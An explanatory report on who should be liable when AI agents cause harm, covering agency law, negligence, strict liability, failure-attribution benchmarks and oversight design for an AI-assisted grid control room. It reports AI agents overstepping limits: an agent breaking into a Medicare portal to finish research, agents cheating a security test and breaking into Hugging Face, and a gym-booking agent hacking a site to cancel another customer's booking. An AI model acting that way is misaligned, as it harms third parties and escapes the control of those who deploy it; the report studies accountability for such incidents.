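One company built the Medicare agent, ran it and set its task, so the responsible party is easy to identify, but it is hard to show exactly what that party did wrong. Responsibility is harder to assign in the gym case because several parties could hold it. TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* repeats lawyer Hayden Delaney's remark to ABC News that only a legal person can be liable. That leaves Andrew, the gym, OpenClaw's developers and the company behind the model.

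### Agents in the legal sense

In law, an *agent* is someone who agrees to act for another person, the *principal*. An agent's acts bind the principal if the principal asked for them or implied they were wanted (*actual authority*), or led outsiders to believe the agent was authorised to do them (*apparent authority*). A principal who later knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act *ratifies* it and is bound by it too.

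Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise a company could escape liability for bad advice or broken promises by replacing its staff with software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, instead treats programs as tools of the people who use them. For many purposes the two views have the same result, because a company can't disclaim responsibility for its tools either.

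Courts have mostly held companies responsible when their AI systems misinform people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare after travelling, which contradicted the airline's own web page. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot's answers, and saw no reason why passengers should have to check the chatbot against the web page. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

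In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier, Google argued that users can check the summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The ruling is a useful answer to companies that expect a human to catch every error, though Schneier acknowledges that it may not stand.

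In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday after he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software to screen applicants. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In 2024 a federal judge let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the work of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither decision found that the software discriminated.

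The agent in *Mobley* is a company, so the theory doesn't depend on whether software can be an agent. The theory also covers a supplier who might otherwise say that the customer made the decision. A firm that supplies software to a grid company could face a similar argument if operators accepted nearly everything the firm's assistant recommended, but *Mobley* rests on the wording of discrimination statutes and doesn't automatically extend to power cuts.

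None of these rulings fits the two Australian incidents well. Air Canada, Google and the employers had deployed their software to do the tasks that people complained about, answering questions or screening applicants. OpenAI hadn't authorised a break-in, and the portal's owners hadn't relied on anything the agent told them. Andrew wanted a better place in the queue, but he tried to reverse the other customer's removal rather than ratify it. Keeping the classes that the agent had booked months ahead, after learning how it got them, would be harder to defend.

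### The employer's bill

Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of the job, including many the employer has forbidden. A delivery company can't escape a claim by showing it told its drivers not to speed. Usually, though, the employer is liable only if the employee was in some sense doing the employer's work rather than pursuing a private project.

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating a program as a company's employee, for liability purposes, if the company controls it and seeks to benefit from it. This suits the Medicare case better than agency law does. OpenAI controlled the agent and sought to benefit from it. The agent had no project of its own and was doing its task, which was to look for data on medical spending, but it did so in a way that would get a human researcher dismissed.

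Employer liability is hard to apply here because it depends on an employee committing a wrong, which a program can't do. A court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. That is easy enough to answer for a break-in, but harder when no human could do the task at that speed or scale. The court would also have to identify the employer. In the toolmaker's case, the manufacturer, the credit firm and the data company each had software working for them, and each could say that the mistake arose elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks the chain of authorisation breaks at such points.

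Andrew is an even worse fit. Employers have to pay partly because they profit from the work and can insure against its risks or spread the cost among their customers. Andrew, who wants to get to the gym before work, can't do any of this very well.

### A defence that California has barred

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law began as AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill's sponsor described it as a simple guardrail that would hold up as the technology changed (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

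Barring developers from arguing that "the agent did it by itself" is simple, but it may do less than supporters hope. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, about the fault of others. A developer can therefore argue instead that "we had no way of foreseeing that it would", which in many cases is nearly the same argument. But a developer that says this will have to give some account of what it tested and what earlier runs had shown.

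The law also leaves the division of responsibility to the courts. Srinivasan notes that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which of them has lost the defence. All three probably have, based on the law's wording. The toolmaker could then sue them all, and each could blame the other two.

### Would a careful company have done this?

*AI Agents & Liability*, a workshop paper by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, reduces negligence to who is best placed to prevent the harm and what care they can reasonably be expected to take.

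The first part is easy to establish for the Medicare portal, because OpenAI chose the task, the model, its safeguards and how much of the internet it could reach. OpenAI could dispute the second part, since in June few people outside the laboratories had seen an agent break into a government site to finish a piece of research. That argument is much weaker now. In July, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a security test got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. A laboratory that gives a similar agent similar freedom today can hardly say it didn't expect a break-in.

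Whether OpenAI took reasonable care after the breach is a separate question. It had recorded the breach by 12 August and sent its email 29 days later. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of the disclosure inadequate. AI unpredictability played no part in this failing, because people who knew about the breach decided when to write and to which address.

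In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo expects American courts to prefer negligence to stricter liability rules if they see AI as socially useful. He accepts that this is harder for victims while the norms of careful AI development are still forming, but thinks it can push companies to test better, as it did in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University adds in the same article that courts needn't always examine how the system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A break-in may support a similar inference, but a wrong credit score might not, because even a well-made system could get one wrong.

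Some lawyers think existing law needs only modest changes. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares proving that an AI system caused harm with proving causation in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be certain that better treatment would have saved the patient. Courts have found ways to handle that uncertainty. Herbosch would also class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This matters in the United States because a manufacturer there is generally liable for such a defect even if it took every precaution, while someone claiming a design defect usually has to show that a better design was feasible.

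Negligence law compensates people for damage, and neither Australian case caused much. Services Australia's staff spent time checking and securing the portal, and somebody lost a place in a queue. Neither loss would be worth a long lawsuit, so the threat of damages gives companies little reason to worry about minor incidents. Aviation investigators, by contrast, most want to hear about such incidents.

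### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, which Germany already imposes on the keeper of a car, someone harmed by an AI agent wouldn't need to prove what a careful laboratory would have done. The laboratory would also have a reason to take precautions that courts haven't yet considered. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly does this for software, but the claimant still has to prove that the software was defective.

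The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the news outlet Transformer. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. It has one Republican backer and is a long way from becoming law.

A rule like this would settle responsibility for the Medicare portal incident quickly and fairly. OpenAI's agent did something unintended to a third party, so OpenAI would pay, without months of argument about what it could have foreseen in June.

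The gym case is more difficult. Andrew connected OpenClaw to a model, reportedly Anthropic's Claude, though nobody has specified which version, and asked it to improve on fourth place. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that any similar software could have done the same and that the latest models from top laboratories usually refuse. If so, the model's developer is well placed to prevent such incidents, which is a good reason to make it pay for what happened. But if the developer always pays, users have less reason to be careful about what they ask for, and the booking software's provider has less reason to fix its security. A court could reduce this problem by letting the developer recover part of the money from the user and the provider.

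If a hobbyist modifies a freely available model and lets it run unsupervised, the original developer may be unable to withdraw or repair it, and the hobbyist may have no money to compensate anyone it harms. Strict liability determines who owes compensation but doesn't ensure that they can pay, so laws that impose it often require insurance as well.

### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Weinstock and Harvard colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain suggest borrowing from medieval English law on animals. Their proposal, as Farrar describes it, sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

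| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | **Pomeranian:** a city's chatbot for small businesses. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | **Fox:** an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. The law mostly tolerates it, but can reach a malicious or very careless creator |
| Higher risk | **Pit bull:** a system that ranks emergency patients or drives a car. The owner faces closer regulation and liability | **Wolf:** agents that earn money, write software and create more agents without meaningful oversight |

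New York's MyCity chatbot, on which the Pomeranian is based, told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but the city offered the chatbot and could correct it. Medieval communities killed wolves rather than looking for an owner to sue.

The scheme is attractive because it makes ownership matter as much as intelligence. A powerful system with an owner who can pay damages may be less of a legal problem than a modest one that belongs to nobody. The scheme also suggests a policy of making sure dangerous systems always have owners, since there is little point in suing a system that has none.

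The categories are harder to apply to the two incidents. The Medicare agent had an obvious owner and did something dangerous, so it looks like a pit bull that got off its lead. But Farrar presents OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as a version of the wolf scenario, although those agents had the same owner. An animal that escapes its owner's control for a night is different from one that never had a keeper, and a rule that treated them alike would reward owners for losing control.

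The gym agent would have looked low-risk when it was given the job, because booking classes is about as harmless as a task can be. But its risk depended on what the model could do when it encountered a badly secured website, which no one could have inferred from the task. Anyone classifying agents by what their users ask of them would have underestimated the risk of this one.

Later English law had a better rule for such cases. The keeper of a normally tame animal was strictly liable for its attacks only if the keeper knew it was dangerous, and an earlier bite was good evidence of that knowledge. By the same reasoning, Andrew could fairly say he was surprised when the agent first got round the gym's limits. If he already knew how it had behaved when he asked it to do something about the waiting list, he was closer to someone letting out a dog that had bitten a person, and OpenAI has had many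 more warnings than Andrew.

### Crimes without an intruder

Computer-crime laws don't solve the problem either. TNW's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* points out that these laws are written for a human intruder who acts with intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to enter the Medicare portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't answer directly when a reporter asked in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

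Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government has accepted recommendations to regulate AI companies more strictly. The government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. One recommendation is a new offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did something harmful that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

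The proposed offence places blame on an earlier human choice, as does the British offence of switching on self-driving in a car that is obviously in a dangerous state. But a company that expects prosecution may search its own records less eagerly, which is a risk that just culture is meant to reduce. Services Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. Penalties for failing to report help only if the regulator can discover what a company has not reported. An arrangement like aviation's might work here, with leniency for incidents that a company finds and reports within days but not for those it hides. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report, but their support will be easier to judge once that duty includes a deadline.

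### Names, logs and delegations

All of these legal routes depend on evidence about what happened. Grid companies already record their operators' spoken orders. Srinivasan wants a similar record whenever one agent hands work to another, covering which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it.

In the toolmaker's case, such a record would show that the search agent had returned a company with the right name but the wrong registration number, and that the rating agent had asked only for a name. A court could then see how each firm contributed. Without the record, the toolmaker knows only that a customer cancelled, and the three companies have every reason to blame one another.

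Logs are of limited use if nobody can connect the agents in them to real organisations. Srinivasan therefore treats *agent identity* as the foundation, a credential that others can check and trace to a developer. A useful record of delegation would also show who gave the agent its task, which accounts and tools it could use, and whether it could pass those permissions to another agent. Andrew's agent presumably had permission to book classes in his name, but nobody had given it permission to cancel anyone else's place, and a clear record would have made that easy to prove.

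Parts of this already exist. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026, with identity as a priority. OpenTelemetry, a project that develops common formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions. Anthropic and Google have each released a protocol through which agents can reach tools or one another across company boundaries. According to Srinivasan, a law requiring anyone to use them is still missing. She also wants legislators to decide how liability divides when no person chose the combination of agents. They could, for instance, presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. Under that rule, the toolmaker would first bring its claim against whoever built the purchasing agent. This is a convenient place to start, but that developer may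 have had less chance than the credit firm to spot the mix-up.

Records don't help until somebody reads them. OpenAI had enough data to reconstruct the Medicare breach, but took up to 54 days to find the incident among billions of runs. Its wider search for similar incidents involves about 50 petabytes of data and 7,000 dedicated processors, and costs more than $500,000 a day. A small firm with a few agents would have far less data to search, but also far less money for the search. Either way, people can't read these logs themselves and will need AI systems to do most of the reading.

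### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers have been testing whether AI systems can identify which agent caused a failure, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues, introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from the failure logs of 127 systems in which several agents work together. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the *decisive error*, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. The researchers gave the logs to language models and asked them to find both.

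The best method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time, but the step where the error occurred only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Showing a model the whole log at once worked better for identifying the agent, while going through the log step by step worked better for locating the error.

Newer methods improved on this within months. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), by Alva West, Yixuan Weng and colleagues, the model generates a possible reason a step went wrong, a small correction, and a prediction of how the next few steps would then have gone. This method found the right step in 47% of the logs from automatically generated systems, compared with 17% for the earlier approach. On logs from systems designed by hand, which are longer and messier, it found the right step in 29%, compared with 12%. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small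 model on failures whose cause was known because the researchers had planted an error in a successful run or repaired one in a failed run. The trained model beat much larger general-purpose models by up to 18 percentage points.

All these results come from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably score higher. Even so, a method that finds the right step in fewer than half of cases is useful to an engineer, who can test its suggestion and try again, but much less useful to a court, which decides once and can't easily rerun the events.

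The definition of a decisive error also covers less than a court would consider, because it identifies a cause without settling who was careless. In the toolmaker's case, the search agent's mix-up is the decisive error because correcting it would have saved the contract. But the credit firm might deserve more of the blame for building a rating agent that would condemn a company because of a matching name.

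A more basic mismatch is that these benchmarks start with tasks that failed, while both of these agents did what they set out to do. Andrew's agent moved its user up a waiting list, as asked, and the Medicare agent found some of the medical spending data it was looking for. A tool that searches for the step that kept an agent from its goal might find nothing wrong with either run.

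## How could responsibility be assigned in an AI-assisted control room?

Assigning responsibility is easier in a grid control room than in a chain of software agents, because the company knows who is on shift, which assistant they use and who approved it. The grid company in the winter power cut could have done most of this work in the autumn, before the assistant went live. It would do best to start from a list of decisions, because a company that starts from a list of people tends to assign responsibility to whoever is at the desk.

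### Who can know, decide and stop

The company assigns responsibility for each decision to someone who can know enough to judge it, has the authority to make it, and can stop it in the time available. The table shows how this applies to the power cut.

| Decision | Time available | Who can know enough | Who can stop it | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a check for old limits | Months | The software firm's engineers | The firm's head of product | The head of product and the software firm |
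| Put the assistant into service | Months | The manager, if the firm shares its tests | The manager | The manager and the grid company |
| Enter a new limit after work on a line | Days | The maintenance engineer | The head of maintenance | The head of maintenance and the grid company |
| Set how many recommendations operators receive | Weeks | The manager | The manager | The manager and the grid company |
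| Accept a recommendation to cut off a district | About 3 minutes | The operator, if the screen shows the limit's age | The operator | The operator for the review, the grid company for what the screen shows |
| Disconnect a line that is about to fail | Under a second | Nobody on shift | Nobody on shift | The engineer who approved the automatic settings, and the grid company |

On the night of the power cut, the operator could have stopped it but didn't know about the heavier cable. The maintenance engineer did know, but was presumably asleep. Besides showing operators the age of each limit, the company could have blocked the assistant from using the limit of any line with an unfinished work order. The block is safer at four in the morning because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an old limit, but operators would get no advice about recently repaired lines.

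MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* describes a matrix that divides decisions between people and AI according to ambiguity and risk. In a control room, the division also has to account for the time available. Ambiguity has to be judged before anyone sees the screen, because a single number presented as certain can make an ambiguous decision look clear.

Each decision needs both a named person, so that somebody does the work, and an organisation, which can pay for harm and will still be there when that person changes jobs. The company also has to revisit these assignments when the assistant changes. BCG's *What happens when AI stops asking permission* (2025) warns that companies often give a successful agent more autonomy or new abilities without a comprehensive review. A named person should therefore have to approve each update.

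### Six hundred recommendations in one shift

Whoever sets the rate of recommendations can make proper review impossible. Suppose the assistant makes 600 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and a proper review of each takes 3 minutes. Reviewing all of them would take 30 hours, but one operator could review at most 240 during the shift, and only by taking no breaks and answering no phone calls.

A more diligent operator might make a better choice of which 240 to review, but the other 360 would still go unreviewed. If responsibility shouldn't exceed ability, the operator can't be responsible for failing to review them. The manager who set the rate was under no time pressure, could have done the same calculation months earlier, and had the authority to change the result. Responsibility for the 360 therefore belongs with the manager and the company.

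The operator could let 360 recommendations lapse instead of accepting them unread, but some overloaded lines would then stay overloaded. The company should decide in advance whether it prefers that. If it tells operators to keep the queue moving, it has chosen to have recommendations accepted unread. The operator should still review the riskiest recommendations first, as far as the screen allows, and report that the queue is unmanageable. An operator who hides the problem to look efficient is partly responsible for it.

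Now suppose the company limits the assistant to 200 recommendations a shift. Suppose also that 1% of recommendations are wrong, that operators catch 80% of the wrong ones they review, and that they accept everything they don't have time to review.

| | 600 per shift | 200 per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to review them all | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| Recommendations nobody reviews | 360 | 0 |
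| Wrong recommendations | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong ones accepted unread | 3.6 | 0 |
| Wrong ones reviewed but still accepted | 0.48 | 0.4 |

At 600 a shift, the operator never reviews about 88% of the errors that get through. At 200, about nine-tenths fewer errors get through, but the operator has had time to examine every one that does. The operator is then responsible for the quality of every review, which is fair as long as the screen shows what a reviewer needs. An inquiry would still have to ask whether another careful operator would have caught the same mistake.

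The company still has to decide what happens to the other 400 recommendations. If they are trivial, the grid loses little without them. If the assistant carries them out on its own, the company has moved them from approval to full delegation, and whoever set the assistant's limits is responsible for them. If the assistant suppresses a warning that mattered, the person who chose the rule for suppressing warnings has to explain why it was suppressed.

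A limit per shift is also too crude for a storm. Forty recommendations in one hour would take two hours to review, even if the rest of the night were quiet. The company would need an hourly limit of at most 20, and probably nearer 15, plus a second operator to call in when the assistant reaches that limit.

Control rooms are under pressure to make decisions faster. ERCOT expects machine-learning tools to let operators make "more informed and faster decisions". The tools could do this if they save operators work elsewhere, but judging each recommendation also takes time. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that constant alerts and advice can overload operators, delaying their responses and causing misunderstandings.

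Other businesses face the same problem. Shimabukuro (2026) transcribes an *MIT Sloan Management Review* video in which remarks by Thomas Davenport, who studies how companies use technology, appear under the heading "Human oversight is becoming performative". The Boston Consulting Group cites a survey it ran with the same magazine, in which 10% of organisations had given AI decision-making powers by late 2025 and respondents expected 35% to have done so within three years. The consultancy EY found that 41% of the organisations it surveyed let AI agents make or approve major business decisions. In the same survey, 99% reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed someone to step in.

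Some companies seem to be becoming less willing to let AI agents act without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's monthly surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% allowed some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered. If companies are restoring human review, they should first work out how much time reviewers have, because a reviewer who has to approve 600 changes a shift would approve most of them without checking.

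### When control changes hands

The company could base the handover rule on the time left. If an overloaded line has at least three minutes, the assistant recommends an action, and nothing happens until the operator approves it. If the line has less time, conventional protection equipment with fixed settings acts instead of the assistant, because an operator's approval after 40 seconds would be a formality. The engineer who approved the settings answers for the result. A 2024 technical report from the standards body ISO, which Sharma and Pursiainen cite, covers the use of such non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

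The assistant should also hand control of a line back to the operator when its inputs become doubtful, for example when nobody has confirmed the line's limit for a month. It should name the doubtful input, and the operator should confirm taking over, much as pilots do. If the operator doesn't confirm within 30 seconds, the alert should go to a second person. Sharma and Pursiainen would accept greater autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. If the company can't arrange this for a decision, it shouldn't name an operator as responsible for that decision.

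Records should show what the operator could have known as well as what they clicked. For each recommendation, the company needs the inputs and their dates, the software version, how long the recommendation was on screen, the operator's response and the number of other recommendations waiting. Queue length is easy to record and could settle many arguments. Accepting bad advice after 20 seconds looks careless if the queue was empty, but much less so if 14 other recommendations were waiting. Operators should give a short reason for accepting a major power cut as well as for rejecting one, so that neither choice requires less paperwork.

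The company could misuse these detailed records to time its staff, which would give operators good reason to resist the record-keeping. The company should agree with operators beforehand that managers can't use the records for routine performance reviews.

### Who investigates, and who pays?

The investigator should be independent of the grid company and the software firm, and have access to both firms' records. Since NERC has no power over suppliers, an American grid company would have to write that access into its contract with the software firm. As in aviation, the investigator's conclusions should stay out of court, but the logs would remain available as evidence.

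The resident in hospital shouldn't have to wait for the investigation. The grid company should pay first, because the resident can easily identify it and it chose the assistant. It could then recover part of the money from the software firm, and the operator would pay nothing unless they had meant to cause harm. Germany's vehicle law treats the keeper of a car similarly. This arrangement might need the power company's agreement, since the law in many places lets it limit what it owes.

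### Named owners in British banks

Since 2016, Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks to name the people responsible for important decisions. A parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers escaped accountability for the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions had been made collectively. It argued that responsibility must rest with individuals, because otherwise no one is held responsible.

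The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, explains how the rules work in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Regulators must approve each senior manager as fit for the post. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each firm keeps a map of who manages what. Some duties come with the job. For example, the chief of operations answers for internal technology. The firm must allocate other duties, such as responsibility for its approach to outsourcing, among its senior managers. The PRA has also issued guidance on senior managers' responsibilities for algorithmic trading, in which software decides what to buy and sell.

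According to IFLR's *PRIMER*, regulators can act against a manager who was responsible for an activity that broke the rules and didn't take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. A failure in the manager's area isn't enough on its own for a penalty.

For example, in April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the main supplier was ready. The manager in the power cut made a similar mistake with the assistant.

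Most senior managers say the rules have worked. In the PRA's survey, 94% of them saw positive changes in behaviour, as did about 95% of firms. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, questions the regulator's optimism and points out that the 120 firms surveyed were less than a tenth of those the PRA regulates. A sample of that size can still be informative if it is well balanced. A bigger problem is that the regulator asked people it supervises whether its own rules had improved them.

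Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banks by the trade association UK Finance. The survey found more caution about risk but less evidence of change among junior staff. UK Finance's *Stocktaking the Senior Managers Regime* reports that the maps also helped firms find "underlaps", or tasks that nobody owned. The missing check on line limits was an underlap between two companies, so the grid company's map would have to include its supplier to show it.

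The rules have also had drawbacks. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that when they began, some bankers avoided senior posts or played down their importance. In interviews described by Oxford Law Blogs (2024), some people praised more careful and better documented decisions, while others complained of managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk to protect themselves. The same managers may be doing both, since a written reason can improve a decision and also protect whoever made it.

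Penalties have been rare, though this may not matter much. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) found that the lack of enforcement mattered little except as a signal, and that firms had more specific complaints about slow approvals, references and recruitment. The PRA couldn't show that the regime had led to larger or more frequent cuts in executives' pay after something went wrong.

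In 2026 the UK government and regulators began to simplify the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* aims to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, and would give regulators two months to decide on an application. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* explains that the first changes came in April and that further cuts need new legislation. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) says the regime is widely regarded as having made firms safer. No study compares similar banks with and without named managers, so there is better evidence that the rules clarified who does what than that they prevented failures.

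### Safety cases, insurance and payment without fault

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 led to 167 deaths. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve.

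A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its recently completed safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The armed forces then made named senior officers, called *duty holders*, personally responsible for the risk to life in the aircraft they operate, and gave them the power to ground those aircraft. The owner of a grid assistant's safety case would likewise need the power to switch the assistant off.

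Compulsory insurance addresses a different problem, the risk that the responsible party can't pay. An insurer can also inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But insurance can make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm they cause. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. Compulsory insurance is therefore a good way to compensate the resident, but the grid company would still need a reason to be careful, such as having to pay a large excess itself.

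Insurers were wary of AI in 2026. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. These might exclude an assistant built on a language model but not one that searches for switching plans in another way, so a grid company would have to read its policy closely. Other firms sell specialist cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI system performs worse than expected. That may not help if the assistant works as it did in tests but relies on old data from the customer.

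Insurers have little history to help them price these risks, and one faulty update could cause losses at many customers on the same day. If a legislature made insurance compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, it would in effect ban the assistants. The state could offer to cover losses above a certain amount, but taxpayers would carry some of the companies' risk.

Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has covered treatment and part of lost earnings for people injured in accidents, regardless of who was at fault. In return, they generally can't sue for compensation. A separate commissioner investigates complaints about health care. The payments don't depend on the investigation, so a doctor can admit a mistake without exposing the hospital to a claim for damages.

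Under a no-fault scheme, serious failures may go uninvestigated. Marie Bismark and colleagues (2006) found that only 2 of 48 New Zealand patients with serious, preventable injuries had complained to the commissioner. Removing liability may also weaken the incentive to be careful. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that no-fault laws for American drivers increased traffic deaths by about 6%, although an earlier study by David Loughran at the research organisation RAND found no clear effect. A no-fault scheme for control rooms should therefore investigate every serious outage automatically and charge companies according to their records.

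| Model | What it would have added in the power cut | What it would have left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Named senior manager | Someone with a personal duty to deal with the database's delays | Compensation for the resident |
| Safety case with an owner | A search for evidence that the limits were current, which would have failed | A guarantee that anyone read the result critically |
| Compulsory insurance | Money for the resident, and perhaps an inspection | An explanation of what happened |
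| No-fault payment with a separate inquiry | Quick payment, and less reason for staff to hide mistakes | Pressure on the company, unless it pays more after an avoidable cut |

The named manager and the safety case apply before harm occurs, while the two payment schemes apply mostly afterward. A grid company could start with the first two, since neither needs a new law or a willing insurer.

### Does naming an owner create a scapegoat?

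MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* treats the difficulty of naming a single culprit for Uber's fatal crash in Tempe as a sign that people must think about responsibility differently. If many people contribute to a failure, making one person responsible for the AI assistant may only move the moral crumple zone from the control room operators to a manager. A company could give the role to a middle manager with no budget and dismiss that manager after the first bad outage.

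This could easily happen. Abarca was the only individual whom regulators fined over TSB's failure, although an independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May had also criticised the bank's board. One reply is that an owner has specific duties and does not take the blame for the whole outcome. The owner of the grid assistant has to find out its weaknesses, set a reviewable rate and withdraw it when necessary. An owner who has taken reasonable steps to fulfil these duties has a defence even if the assistant fails. But UK Finance reports that senior managers have worried about what "reasonable steps" means in their daily work. The grid company should therefore write down examples of such steps before an accident, including how often the owner must check the age of the limits.

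Naming an owner also doesn't remove anyone else's duties. The PRA says individual accountability doesn't replace the board's responsibility for overseeing the firm, and TSB's fine was almost 600 times Abarca's. In the power cut, the software firm would still be responsible for the missing check and the head of maintenance for the missing entry. Leaving the owner unnamed doesn't prevent scapegoating, because the operator's name is already in the log.

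An owner who lacks the power to do the job is still unprotected. Before accepting the role, the manager should be able to insist on a budget, access to the supplier's test results and authority to switch the assistant off without asking permission. If the manager then asks for two people to clear the database backlog and an executive refuses, the refusal should go into the same file as the assistant's approval. The executive should answer for any power cut those two people would have prevented.
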